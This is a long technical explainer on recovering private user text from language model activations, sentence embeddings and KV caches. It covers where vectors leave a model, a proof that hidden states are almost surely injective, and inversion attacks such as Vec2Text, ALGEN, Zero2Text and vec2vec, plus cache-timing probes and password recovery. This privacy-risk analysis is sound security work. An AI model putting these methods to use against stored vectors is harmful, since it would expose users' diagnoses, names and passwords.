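# Recovering user data from language model activations: privacy risks for monitoring, logging and outside oversight

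## Activations and the places where they leave the model

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a language model computes between reading a text and producing an answer. They come in fixed-length lists called vectors, and the model computes hundreds of these for even a short question. For years engineers treated vectors as safer to store or share than the original text, because a person looking at the numbers can't read a diagnosis, for example, from them. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, warned early against trusting a representation just because it is "simply a vector of real numbers".

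Inversion is the recovery of all or part of a text from vectors computed from it. How much someone can recover depends on which vectors they have and what else they know.

### One question on its way through a model

Suppose a user types, "I take lithium for bipolar disorder. Is ibuprofen safe?" The question is sensible because ibuprofen can raise lithium levels in the blood, but the message also reveals a psychiatric diagnosis to anyone who reads it.

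Most chat assistants are decoder-only transformers, which process text from left to right and predict what comes next. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 128,000 entries in Meta's Llama 3). If each word or punctuation mark is one token, the lithium question has eleven. The example uses that count for simplicity, although a real tokenizer may well split "ibuprofen" and a real service adds its own instructions around the question.

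The model uses each token's number to look up a row in a large table. The row is a vector called the token's input embedding. At this stage the vector for "lithium" is the same in every prompt, so anyone with the table can recover the word by finding the matching row.

Then come the layers. In a simplified form of the notation that Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, use:

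h₀ = (e₁, e₂, …, e₁₁)  and  hⱼ = Blockⱼ(hⱼ₋₁)

The input embeddings are e₁ to e₁₁. Each block takes in eleven vectors and outputs eleven new ones. The vector a block outputs for one token is called a hidden state, or activation.

A block mixes information across tokens in a step called attention. For each token, it multiplies the incoming hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the corresponding values. A small network then transforms each token's vector separately. Because attention excludes later tokens, the hidden state at "lithium" can reflect "I take lithium" but nothing after it, while the state at the final question mark can reflect the whole question.

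The 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 has 36 layers, each of which produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token, according to *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025). A nine-word question split into 11 tokens therefore produces 396 hidden states, or about 1.6 million numbers.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by an output matrix. This yields one score, a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The model picks a next token, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete. Each new token needs the keys and values of the earlier ones, so the model keeps them in memory, in the KV cache, rather than computing them again every time. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the cache's entries correspond one to one with the tokens of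 the user's input.

### Sentence embeddings

A sentence embedding, by contrast, is a single fixed-length vector that an embedding model produces for a whole passage. Developers train these models to give texts with related meanings nearby vectors. The vector for the lithium question should be close to the vector for a leaflet on painkillers and mood stabilisers, even if the two texts share few words.

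Most embedding models are also transformers, so they start with one vector per token and must then reduce these to a single vector. The model in *Gemini Embedding* (2025) averages them. *EmbeddingGemma* (2025) compares several methods and finds that averaging works best. Decoder-only models more commonly keep only the last token's vector, according to the survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025), since only that vector is computed from the full text. Qwen3's embedding models do this by appending an end marker and taking its hidden state from the last layer. They represent the lithium question with 4,096 numbers instead of 1.6 million.

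*ReverseEOL* (2026) points out that the last token's hidden state in an ordinary chat model is geared more towards predicting the next token than summarizing the text, so it is not a sentence embedding in this sense. A log with one hidden state per prompt can therefore retain different information from a database with one embedding per document, even if the two look alike on disk.

### Where the vectors go

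Vector databases are the most familiar case. A clinic that wants to search its notes by meaning can compute an embedding for each note and send the embeddings to a hosted search service. The service never receives the text and returns only the index of the matching document (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023, *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*). But the operator and anyone who breaks into the service can see every embedding.

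Large services now use one group of machines to read the prompt ("prefill") and another to write the answer ("decode"), so every request sends a full KV cache over the network from the first group to the second. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) lists DeepSeek and Google's Gemini among the deployments that work this way. Until recently this traffic stayed inside one datacenter, because the cache for a long prompt can reach tens of gigabytes. In *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), engineers from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University send it between datacenters over ordinary Ethernet. Newer "hybrid" models make this practical because their caches are smaller. They keep keys and values for every token in only a minority of layers (one in four in Qwen3.5-397B) and a small, fixed-size state in the others. An eavesdropper on a link between datacenters would find vectors from fewer layers,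 but the older, larger caches would not have been sent over such a link at all.

Users normally have an encrypted connection to the service, but Luo and colleagues write that operators almost always process, move and store the cache in plaintext, because encrypting gigabytes would slow the answer too much. Some services run the model in a trusted execution environment, an area of hardware that the machine's owner cannot look into. Even then, high-throughput designs put the cache outside this area, where the cloud provider holds it without having to break the hardware's protections.

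Services also keep caches so that they don't have to process the same opening of a prompt twice. *To Keep or Not to Keep* (2026) studies what to keep in a cache pool shared between servers. OpenAI states that its prompt cache holds key and value tensors (arrays of numbers), not the tokens themselves, and that it may store these tensors encrypted, next to the GPU, for up to 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* documentation, the company holds them only in memory and deletes them promptly after a minimum lifetime of five minutes or one hour. Neither company shares caches between customer organisations.

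In split inference, the user's device runs the first few layers of the model and sends the resulting activations to a server, which runs the rest. If a phone ran two layers on the lithium question, it would send eleven vectors of 4,096 numbers, and the server would receive nothing else of the input. Fan and colleagues give medical queries and diary entries as examples of text that people would rather not send directly to a cloud server. In some versions, several servers share the layers, and each receives hidden states.

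Safety work creates further copies of activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations and returns a score for one property, such as whether a prompt is an attempt to get round the model's rules. The company running the model already has the text, so the concern is who else might get the activations, such as a vendor that supplies the probe or staff who can open the logs but not the conversations. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) consider an outside auditor who has permission to inspect internal states but secretly keeps them to work on later.

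Researchers routinely save activations. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), a study of how models represent diagnostic evidence, ran prompts through three open models and extracted one vector per prompt from each model, at the final prompt token after the second-to-last layer. The prompts came from benchmarks, but the same few lines of code would work on real patients' questions, and anyone who received the resulting file would have the vectors.

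### What makes one exposure worse than another

How much text an attacker can recover depends first on the number of vectors. With one vector per token, the attacker can work on each token separately and can count the vectors to learn the prompt's length. A single vector for a whole passage has to represent all of the text in a few thousand numbers, which gets harder as the passage grows.

Early layers stay close to the input embeddings, while later layers hold more abstract mixtures used to predict the next token. This mixing need not destroy information, so it was never safe to infer, as many engineers did, that deep states were irreversible. Fan and colleagues cite a proof that distinct prompts almost surely produce distinct activations.

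The attacker's access to the model also matters. An attacker with white-box access knows the weights, and can run the model and check any candidate text against the stolen vectors. Black-box access means the weights are unknown, but the term covers a wide range of situations. Song and Raghunathan use it for an attacker who can still compute the embedding of any text, which is enough to check candidates. An attacker who has a file of old vectors and cannot query the model is much worse off. Some cases fall between white-box and black-box access, because many private models are fine-tuned versions of public ones, and an attacker who identifies the public model already has a good approximation of the private model's weights.

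Finally, an attacker may have texts paired with their vectors and can train a decoder on them. Anyone who can query the model can produce such pairs cheaply. Morris and colleagues note that embedding five million documents of 70 tokens each cost $35 at 2023 prices. How well the decoder works depends partly on how closely its training texts resemble the target, since a decoder trained on general web text, for example, will have seen few questions about lithium.

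The typical situation in each place looks roughly like this:

| Place | Vectors exposed | Layer | Does the recipient know the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector database | One per passage | Usually the last, pooled | Often not, but may be able to query the model |
| KV cache | A key and a value per token | All layers with full attention | Cloud provider: usually |
| Split inference | One per token | An early one | Usually |
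| Safety monitoring | One or many per prompt | Often a middle one | Operator: yes. Outside vendor: perhaps not |
| Research logs | One per prompt up to all of them | The researcher's choice | Yes, for open models |
| Outside audit | Whatever the parties agree | Whatever the parties agree | Often not |

### What an outsider could learn

The most obvious harm is full recovery of the text, which lets anyone who holds the vectors read the lithium question and any name or password in the prompt.

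Attribute inference needs much less than reconstructing the text, because the attacker deduces a single trait, such as "this person has a psychiatric condition". Song and Raghunathan concentrate on attackers with only ten to fifty labelled examples per category. Their main case is authorship, which the text need not state. A defence that scrambles word order might prevent reconstruction without preventing attribute inference.

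Third, an attacker can confirm a guess. An employer who suspects what an employee asked can compute the embedding of the suspected text and compare it with the employee's. Morris and colleagues write that if the two embeddings match perfectly, the attacker can be sure, because collisions are rare enough to ignore. With shared KV caches, the attacker does not need the vectors. *CachePrune* (2026) describes an attack that sends a request containing the suspected text and times the reply. A faster reply suggests that the service had already cached those tokens from someone else's request.

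This timing trick has limits. Common software manages the cache in blocks of 16 tokens, and Luo and colleagues calculate that with a vocabulary of about 100,000, a blind search would involve 100,000¹⁶ combinations per block. That rules out brute force, but an attacker could still make a good guess at a standard form with one blank to fill in. OpenAI caches nothing shorter than 1,024 tokens on its recent models, so the lithium question would be exposed only as part of a longer prompt. The company still advises developers whose customers share one account to give each customer a separate cache key, and names "cache-hit probing" as a reason.

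Membership inference concerns a dataset rather than a prompt. The attacker already has a text and wants to know whether it was in the dataset, usually the model's training data. For example, if a hospital fine-tuned a model on messages from its psychiatric patients, an attacker who established that a message was in the training data would learn that its author was a patient. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likewise lists membership inference separately from data reconstruction in its taxonomy of attacks.

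### Scoring a recovered text

Researchers measure full recovery with a handful of scores. Exact match is the share of texts that the attack reproduces perfectly. Token F1 measures overlap. If precision P is the share of recovered tokens that are correct, and recall R is the share of true tokens that the attack found, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 does not depend on word order. BLEU and ROUGE partly do, because they compare runs or sequences of words. Cosine similarity compares the sentence embeddings of the two texts, so a good paraphrase scores high.

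Exact match is a strict test, especially for long prompts. An attack that got each token right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would reproduce the eleven tokens of the lithium question perfectly about 90% of the time. For the longest medical prompt that Dong and colleagues used, which has 4,112 tokens, the chance of a perfect copy would be about one in a billion billion, even though about 4,070 tokens would be correct. An exact-match rate of zero on long prompts therefore doesn't show that the text is protected.

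F1 also falls short because it weights every token equally. Suppose one attack returns "I take lithium for bipolar illness. Is ibuprofen okay?" and another returns "I take aspirin for joint disorder. Is ibuprofen safe?" Neither is an exact match, and each has nine of its eleven tokens right, for an F1 of 82%. But only the first reveals the user's diagnosis and the drug taken for it. It therefore helps to count the recovered sensitive items as well. Morris and colleagues do this with clinical notes, reporting the share of patients' first names, last names and full names that their attack recovered.

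## Why hidden states keep the prompt

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, proved that a complete decoder-only model almost surely gives different prompts different hidden states. This holds even though many parts of a transformer discard information, which gave some basis to the old belief that deep activations are irreversible. Layer normalisation rescales each vector to a standard size, so a vector and its double come out almost the same. Attention takes weighted averages, and many different sets of numbers have the same average.

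A function is injective if it never gives two different inputs the same output. Whether a function is injective depends on which inputs are allowed. Squaring is not injective on all numbers, since 3 and −3 both give 9, but it is injective on 1, 2 and 3. The theorem in *Language models are injective and hence invertible* covers only the possible prompts, which form a finite list of all token sequences up to the model's maximum length. A blog post with the same title calls the paper's title arguably misleading or deliberately provocative, since most functions inside a transformer are not injective. The post is right about those functions, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because a layer could in principle receive any vector, not only those that prompts produce.

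### The theorem

Let r(s; θ) be the hidden state at the last token, after the last layer, when a model with parameters θ reads the prompt s. Nikolaou and colleagues start from random parameters θ₀ and train for any finite number of steps T. With probability one over the random start,

s ≠ s′  ⇒  r(s; θ_T) ≠ r(s′; θ_T)

for every pair of prompts that fit in the context window. The argument also works for a model cut off after any given layer, so it applies to the middle-layer states that probes often read.

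An earlier proof by Sutter and colleagues covered the full set of states, one per token, and only in untrained models. The newer theorem applies to a single vector. For the lithium question, it implies that the 4,096 numbers at the final question mark differ from those at the end of every other possible prompt.

### How the proof works

Take the lithium question and a second prompt that has "aspirin" in place of "lithium". Hold both prompts fixed, let the parameters vary, and define the squared distance between the two final states:

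h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide exactly where h is zero.

The proof begins by showing that h is real-analytic, which means that near every point a convergent power series gives its exact value. Matrix multiplication is a polynomial, attention weights are exponentials divided by a positive sum, and layer normalisation divides by a square root that a small added constant keeps above zero. The usual smooth activation functions are also analytic, and combining analytic functions gives another analytic function. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, just as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has no area. This does not hold for the older activation function ReLU, max(0, x), which is not smooth and is zero on half the number line without being zero everywhere.

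One parameter setting that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out "zero everywhere". If the prompts have different last tokens or different lengths, such a setting is easy to find. With all the weights in the blocks set to zero, the last state is just a token vector plus a position vector, and those vectors can be chosen so that the two last states differ. The lithium and aspirin prompts are harder because both have eleven tokens and end in a question mark, so the difference has to get from position three to position eleven. Nikolaou and colleagues build an attention head that puts nearly all of the last token's attention on the position where the prompts differ, and give the two words different values there. The other heads and the later layers do nothing, so the difference reaches the output. A model with these parameters would be useless for language, but h is positive there,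 so the parameter settings where these two prompts collide have no volume. Because the list of prompts is finite, the settings where any pair collides have no volume either, and a random starting point misses them with probability one.

Training could still be a problem if it pushed many different starting points into the collision set. One step of gradient descent replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η the step size. The determinant of I − η∇²L(θ) measures how much the step stretches or shrinks volume around θ. It is analytic too, so again a single non-zero value will do. With all parameters at zero, it equals

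(1 − η²‖w‖²)^d

where d is the length of the hidden state and w is the difference between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the distribution that the model should predict. The length of w is always below one, so the expression is positive for any step size between 0 and 1. Outside a set of measure zero, then, a training step may stretch or bend a region of parameter space but cannot flatten it. After any finite number of steps, the probability of being in the collision set is still zero.

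Probability zero does not mean impossible. Anyone can build a model with collisions by giving two vocabulary entries the same embedding.

### Which models it covers

The proof covers gradient descent on the full dataset, on batches or on single examples, with step sizes between 0 and 1. Developers usually train large language models with Adam or a close variant, which rescales each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) includes Adam among the optimisers that preserve injectivity, but it writes the update as θ − η∇L(θ), which is plain gradient descent. Adam's update also depends on the running averages, so the volume argument would have to be redone. It would be surprising if Adam moved a model's parameters into such a thin set, but neither paper proves that it doesn't.

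The smoothness assumption fits current practice well. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and all use analytic activation functions.

The theorem as stated does not carry over automatically to most current models, because they encode position differently. The model in the proof has a learned vector for each position, as GPT-2 does. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, and leave the values unchanged. This means different prompts can produce exactly the same last state. If a prompt is one token repeated, all the values are identical, so their weighted average is the same whatever the weights, and the last state is the same after two repetitions as after a hundred. No one's privacy depends on such prompts, and a special marker at the start of every prompt, such as the one Llama's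 tokenizer adds, removes this collision.

### The search for collisions

Experiments can test the models that the proof leaves out. Nikolaou and colleagues drew 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large collections of mostly web text and a set of Python code. They compared the last-token states of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion comparisons per layer, and found no collisions in any model. In their plots, the threshold for a collision is a distance of 10⁻⁶.

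They also repeated the test on quantised models, whose weights take up fewer bits. These are the smallest distances they report:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer | Last layer, 32-bit weights (quantisation test) | Last layer, 8-bit weights | Last layer, 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 | 1.274 | 6.597 | 2.281 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 | 1.136 | 2.692 | 1.748 |
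| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 | 8.780 | 20.956 | 18.368 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 | – | – | – |

Some of the figures are inconsistent. The fourth and fifth columns should match if they describe the same models and prompts, but Llama's minimum is 0.620 in one and 1.274 in the other. Mistral's is 1.274 and 1.136 respectively, while an appendix gives 1.146 for one of its closest pairs. The repeated 1.274 may be a copying error, or the two tests may have used different prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues write that quantisation more than doubles the minimum distance. Compared with the 32-bit column, 8-bit weights do more than double it, but 4-bit weights raise it by only 79% for Llama and 54% for Mistral.

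None of this undermines the main result, since even the smallest distance in the table is a thousand times the threshold. The increase in distance from layer to layer is harder to interpret, because distances also grow when the vectors get longer.

For a more targeted search, Nikolaou and colleagues added every vocabulary token in turn to each of the ten prompts with the closest states, then compared the results. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model, again with no collision. That number fits Google's Gemma 3, whose vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens gives 34 billion pairs for each prompt. GPT-2, the other model in this test, has only 50,257 tokens, so the same procedure would give about 13 billion pairs in total.

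Even hundreds of billions of pairs are a tiny sample, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10⁵⁶ eleven-token prompts. The search shows that the hidden states of ordinary prompts stay well apart, but it can't rule out rare collisions.

Another experiment is more informative about privacy. Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 50-token openings from Wikipedia and added the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox to each, so that the next word was always "dog". If the last state held only what the model needs to predict that word, the 10,000 states could have been nearly identical. The closest two were 3.5 apart in Mistral's last layer and 6.2 apart in Llama's. The last state therefore depends on earlier text even when that text makes no difference to the next word.

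### What finite precision changes

The proof treats activations as real numbers with endlessly many digits, but a computer stores each one in a fixed number of bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, so it can have at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different values. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes log₂ 128,000 ≈ 16.97 bits. The number of possible prompts of n tokens exceeds the number of possible vectors once

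16.97 × n > 65,536, that is, when n is above roughly 3,860.

Beyond that length, some different prompts must have the same last-token state, no matter how the model was trained. Llama 3.1 accepts prompts of about 128,000 tokens, so on real hardware the theorem cannot hold for its whole context window.

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, use a similar count in the other direction, to limit how much text a model can produce from a given number of vectors. If each coordinate lies between −r and r and the model cannot distinguish values closer than ε, then m input vectors of length d can lead to at most

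(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

different outputs. To test this, they froze several models and adjusted between one and five input vectors until the model reproduced a chosen text exactly. This worked almost every time up to a certain length and then failed abruptly, and the critical length grew in proportion to the number of vectors. For passages from books, the simplest form of their bound was 8 to 20 times higher than the length they actually reached. So the raw number of bits probably overstates how much text a vector can hold in practice, although these were vectors tuned for the purpose and not states that a model computed while reading.

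The same experiment worked for longer passages of book text than of random tokens. Meyer and colleagues think this is because the model can use the structure of natural text, which leaves less to store. An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for a token of probability p, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit and a one-in-a-thousand token takes about ten. In the lithium question, "disorder" is almost certain after "bipolar" and takes almost no bits, while "lithium" takes many more. If a text averaged three bits per token, 65,536 bits would be enough for about 21,800 tokens.

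The limit does not protect short messages. The lithium question takes only 187 bits, or 0.3% of the space in one hidden state, even if its predictability isn't used to shorten the encoding. Names and account numbers are harder to predict than the words around them, but a random 16-digit number still takes only about 53 bits.

Limited precision can erase the difference between two prompts' last-token states well before a vector reaches its capacity. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token once more. They proved that the two last-token states get arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, provided that the influence of position fades with distance. In exact arithmetic the states could still differ, but rounding eventually makes them equal, and sooner in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format that keeps only two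 or three significant digits. In a related test, they asked Google's Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a long row of ones ending in a zero, and it began to answer "one" at around 300 digits.

The closest pairs in the collision search fit this pattern. For Llama and Mistral, most were pairs of Python files that differed only in the number of blank lines at the end. This suggests that rounding is most likely to erase how many times something was repeated, which rarely matters for privacy.

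### Different states can still be hard to decode

An injective function has an inverse on its outputs, which is what "hence invertible" means in the paper's title, but that inverse may be impractical to compute. For example, encryption with a fixed key turns different messages into different ciphertexts, but they are unreadable without the key. Nikolaou and colleagues say that a prompt can in principle be recovered from its last state alone, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

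*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) tests how much text a decoder can recover from a language model's hidden state. Badger argues that recovery should be judged by what is possible with a realistic amount of computing, and sets the limit at about 24 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Badger froze small transformers and trained a second network to reproduce passages of up to 512 tokens from the last token's state. The decoder put the right token in the right place 5.0% of the time for a model trained to predict the next token and 4.7% of the time for an untrained one. When Badger instead trained the first network to preserve its input, then froze it and trained a new decoder in the same way, accuracy rose to 33.5%, so the decoding method alone does not explain the low scores.

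These results don't show that the information was missing, either. Each state had 512 numbers, which at 16 bits each could hold 8,192 bits, while 512 tokens from the 8,000-token vocabulary that Badger mostly used need at most about 6,700 bits. The decoder also did badly on the untrained model, even though the injectivity proof is most secure for randomly initialised models. Badger's models were far smaller than current chatbots. The score also doesn't count good paraphrases or correct words in the wrong place, so a decoder could score 5% and still reveal what a passage was about.

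Someone with only the last hidden state of an eleven-token prompt would need up to 10⁵⁶ attempts to find the prompt by checking every possibility. With the states at all eleven positions, they could test one token at a time and would need at most 1.4 million attempts. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT. They draw the legal conclusion that a company storing hidden states is in effect handling the user's exact words. This conclusion is much stronger for a full set of states than for a single state.

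## Recovering text from a sentence embedding

Someone who steals a sentence embedding has one vector for the whole text, so they can't work through it token by token. The earliest attacks therefore recovered only part of the content. Song and Raghunathan's 2020 attack returned a set of likely words in no particular order. In 2023, Li, Xu and Song introduced the generative embedding inversion attack (GEIA), in which a decoder receives the embedding in place of a first word and then writes a sentence. Morris and colleagues ran both attacks on 32-token Wikipedia passages. The unordered words had a token F1 of 51% and GEIA's sentences 47%, and neither attack reproduced any passage exactly.

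### Vec2Text

Morris and colleagues' own attack, Vec2Text, gets much further because it checks and revises its guesses. If φ is the embedding model and e the stolen vector, the attacker wants the text whose embedding points most nearly in the same direction as e:

x̂ = argmax cos(φ(x), e), over all texts x

Trying every text is out of the question, so the attacker trains two networks, an inverter and a corrector, to guide the search:

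1. The inverter reads e and writes a first guess.
2. The attacker sends the guess to the embedding model and gets back its vector, ê.
3. The corrector receives e, ê, the difference e − ê and the words of the guess, and writes a new guess.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the vectors match or the rounds run out.

The corrector is a text-to-text transformer, which takes one vector per token as input. A small network expands each of the three vectors into 16 token-sized ones, and the corrector receives these along with the words of the guess. Its training data pairs many wrong guesses with the true texts, and from these it learns which edits go with which differences between embeddings. If the first guess at the lithium question had "depression" in place of "bipolar disorder", e − ê would reflect that mistake.

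In one example, the target was a sentence about the German painter and glass artist Nabo Gass, with his birth date and birthplace. The first guess had the right name and country but the wrong year, day and town. The second had the right year but still the wrong day and town, even though its cosine similarity to the target was already 0.99. A similarity close to one therefore doesn't guarantee that the details are right. The third guess lacked only a comma, and the fourth matched the target exactly.

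Most of Vec2Text's accuracy comes from embedding each guess before revising it. After 50 rounds, Vec2Text had reproduced 52.0% of 32-token passages exactly, while a version that revised its guesses without embedding them reproduced 4.2%. The starting point hardly matters. After 20 rounds, the attack recovered 50.0% of passages when it started from random tokens and 51.6% when it started from the inverter's guess.

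Morris and colleagues got their best results by keeping eight guesses in each round instead of one. With this search, they recovered 92.0% of 32-token Wikipedia passages word for word from embeddings made by GTR-base, an open model. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, they recovered 60.9% of web passages of about 32 tokens, but only 8.0% of those of about 81 tokens.

Vec2Text was also tested on 32-token extracts from hospital notes that contained invented patient names. It recovered 89.2% of the full names, compared with 10.8% for the inverter alone, and 26.0% of the extracts exactly. It did best on general words such as "arrived" and worst on specific ones such as "hypoxic". It recovered the surname "Arntson" as "Arpson", which would probably still identify the patient to someone with a list of names.

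To recover text this way, an attacker needs the stolen vector, query access to the embedding model that produced it, and millions of texts paired with their vectors. The attacker can generate those pairs through query access, so only the target vector has to leak. Training the slowest recovery model took about two days on four GPUs.

### The 2025 replication

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reran the released Vec2Text models rather than training new ones, so they checked the measurements but not the training. They recovered 94.0% of the GTR-base passages, slightly more than the original 92.0%, and 8.1% of the 81-token OpenAI passages. They could not check the 60.9% result because Morris and colleagues never released the model behind it. The OpenAI model that Morris and colleagues did release, trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, recovered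 only 4.8% of the 32-token passages.

Seputis and colleagues conclude that inversion models work best on texts of the length they were trained on, but length can't be the whole explanation. The same 128-token model reached a BLEU score of 95.1 on questions from Quora, which average 16 tokens, and only 43.4 on the 32-token web passages. The Quora questions are mostly complete, while many of the web passages stop mid-sentence at the 32nd token. A model trained mainly on complete passages may reconstruct such fragments poorly.

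The replication found weaker results than the original on most other kinds of text. For biomedical texts, BLEU was 8.6, compared with 22.8 in the original. Seputis and colleagues suspect that Morris and colleagues used versions of the model with more training, and note that some of the original samples had as few as 90 texts.

They also embedded passwords from a 2015 leak, 1,000 at each of three strength levels. The attack on OpenAI's model recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones, while the attack on GTR-base recovered none. Text without a clear meaning can therefore be recovered, although a long random string is much safer than a name followed by two digits.

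### Attacks that need fewer pairs

Some attackers can't query the embedding model to make millions of text-embedding pairs, and others may not want the provider to see so many requests. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024), or TEIA, assumes the attacker has a small leaked set of pairs and makes no queries. The attacker trains a substitute that imitates the hidden embedding model, then uses it to train the decoder. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) reports that in one test on OpenAI embeddings, TEIA reached a ROUGE-L score of 22, compared with 14 for GEIA.

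Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, separate the decoder from the model under attack. The attacker trains a decoder for their own embedding model on 150,000 public texts, which takes three hours on one GPU. They then need a way to convert the stolen vectors into vectors that this decoder can read. For that they use up to 1,000 texts whose embeddings from the victim's model they already have. If each row of E_V is the victim's embedding of one text, and the same row of E_A is the attacker's embedding of it, the attacker looks for a matrix W such that E_V W ≈ E_A. The least-squares solution is

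W = (E_Vᵀ E_V)⁻¹ E_Vᵀ E_A

The attacker multiplies a stolen vector by W and passes the result to the decoder. The inverse in the formula exists only if there are at least as many pairs as there are numbers in the victim's vector. With 1,000 pairs and 1,536-number vectors, many matrices fit the pairs perfectly, and the attacker can use the pseudo-inverse to pick the smallest one.

With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN reached a ROUGE-L of about 41 on two OpenAI models. The decoder scored only 54 on the attacker's own embeddings, so much of the loss comes from the decoder rather than the conversion. A single pair gave a ROUGE-L of about 10, compared with 7 for random vectors, though Chen and colleagues write that one pair is enough for a partially successful attack. For names (of people, places, organisations and so on), dates and numbers, the F1 was only 22% on OpenAI embeddings.

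An attacker may not need to know the language of the original text. An English decoder produced "a chemical compound composed of carbon" from the embedding of a French sentence about an organic compound containing only carbon.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, do without leaked pairs and without training, but they need to query the victim's embedding model while the attack runs. Their attack builds the text one token at a time. A small language model proposes up to 1,000 continuations, and the attacker's own embedding model computes a vector for each. A matrix W converts these vectors into estimates of what the victim's model would produce. The attacker sends the most promising candidates to the real model and uses its answers to improve W by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large entries and so stays stable with few examples. Each candidate then gets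 the score

Z(language-model logit) + c × Z(cosine similarity to e)

where Z puts the two parts on the same scale and c measures how well W has predicted the real embeddings. While W is poor, the attack gives more weight to fluency. It keeps the ten best partial texts and moves on to the next token, up to a limit of 32.

The attack takes 2,180 queries per text on average, but most are short, and together they would cost about a seventh of a cent at the 2023 price that Morris and colleagues cite. Its ROUGE-L score was about 25 on two newer OpenAI models, for both web passages and medical abstracts. In one example from an open model, the original text described BACnet as a communication protocol for building automation and heating systems. The attack recovered the name and purpose but added a claim that was not in the original, that BACnet was the most widely used protocol in the industry.

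Kim and colleagues report that Zero2Text achieves 1.8 times the ROUGE-L of ALGEN and 6.4 times the BLEU-2 of Vec2Text. Both earlier methods had only 1,000 training pairs, from a different kind of text. Vec2Text normally trains on millions, so the comparison shows that Zero2Text works better when training data is scarce, but not that it beats Vec2Text with its usual training.

Xiao (2026), in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tries to avoid the repeated queries as well. The attack uses a diffusion model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes instead of writing from left to right.

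### Translating vectors from an unknown model

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker with even less information. The attacker has a large collection of vectors from an unknown model, but has no matching texts and cannot query the model. They know only that the vectors represent text in, say, English. The method, vec2vec, relies on different embedding models arranging texts in similar patterns, so that an attacker could align two sets of vectors from those patterns alone.

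The attacker embeds unrelated public texts with their own model and trains a translator between those embeddings and the target embeddings. A second network is trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator is trained to produce vectors that the second network misclassifies as real. Translating a vector into the other embedding space and back must also return roughly the original, and vectors that were close together must stay close after translation.

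On text similar to the training data, the translated vector was closer to the correct vector than to any of 8,191 others in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of models. On medical records, the rate ranged from 1% to 100%. For one pair of models, the success rate fell from 92% with a million stolen vectors to 81% with 50,000 and 1% with 10,000, so a small clinic's database would probably be too small for this attack.

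A good translation reveals topics and traits more than wording. Jha and colleagues picked the ten most likely of 2,673 disease descriptions for each medical record. When the two embedding models had different base models, at least one of the ten was correct for 9% to 36% of records. An attacker with the right model would have succeeded for 76% to 100%. When the base models were the same, the attack worked better without any translation. For the most favourable pair of models, GPT-4o judged that reconstructions revealed some information about 80% of 50 company emails, but this standard is easy to meet. For example, an email about an expense report came back as a phrase about an "upcoming expense statement".

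Attackers can often avoid this handicap by finding out which embedding model a service uses. The length of the vectors narrows the choice. Raelijohn and colleagues show how to identify the model without seeing any vectors, if the service searches public documents and its model is on a list of known candidates. The attacker sends the service a query, runs the same query over the same documents with each candidate model, and rules out every candidate that retrieves a different set. Strings of random letters can work as queries because models have no common way of embedding them.

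The requirements compare as follows:

| Attack | Text–vector pairs from the victim's model | Queries during the attack | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text | Millions, which the attacker can make | About 3,100 per text for a thorough search | Exact copies of many short texts |
| TEIA | Up to about 8,000, leaked | None | Some of the wording |
| ALGEN | Up to 1,000, leaked or made | None | The topic and some of the wording |
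| Zero2Text | None in advance | About 2,200 per text | The topic, some names and phrases |
| vec2vec | None, but tens of thousands of vectors | None | Topics, some traits and details |

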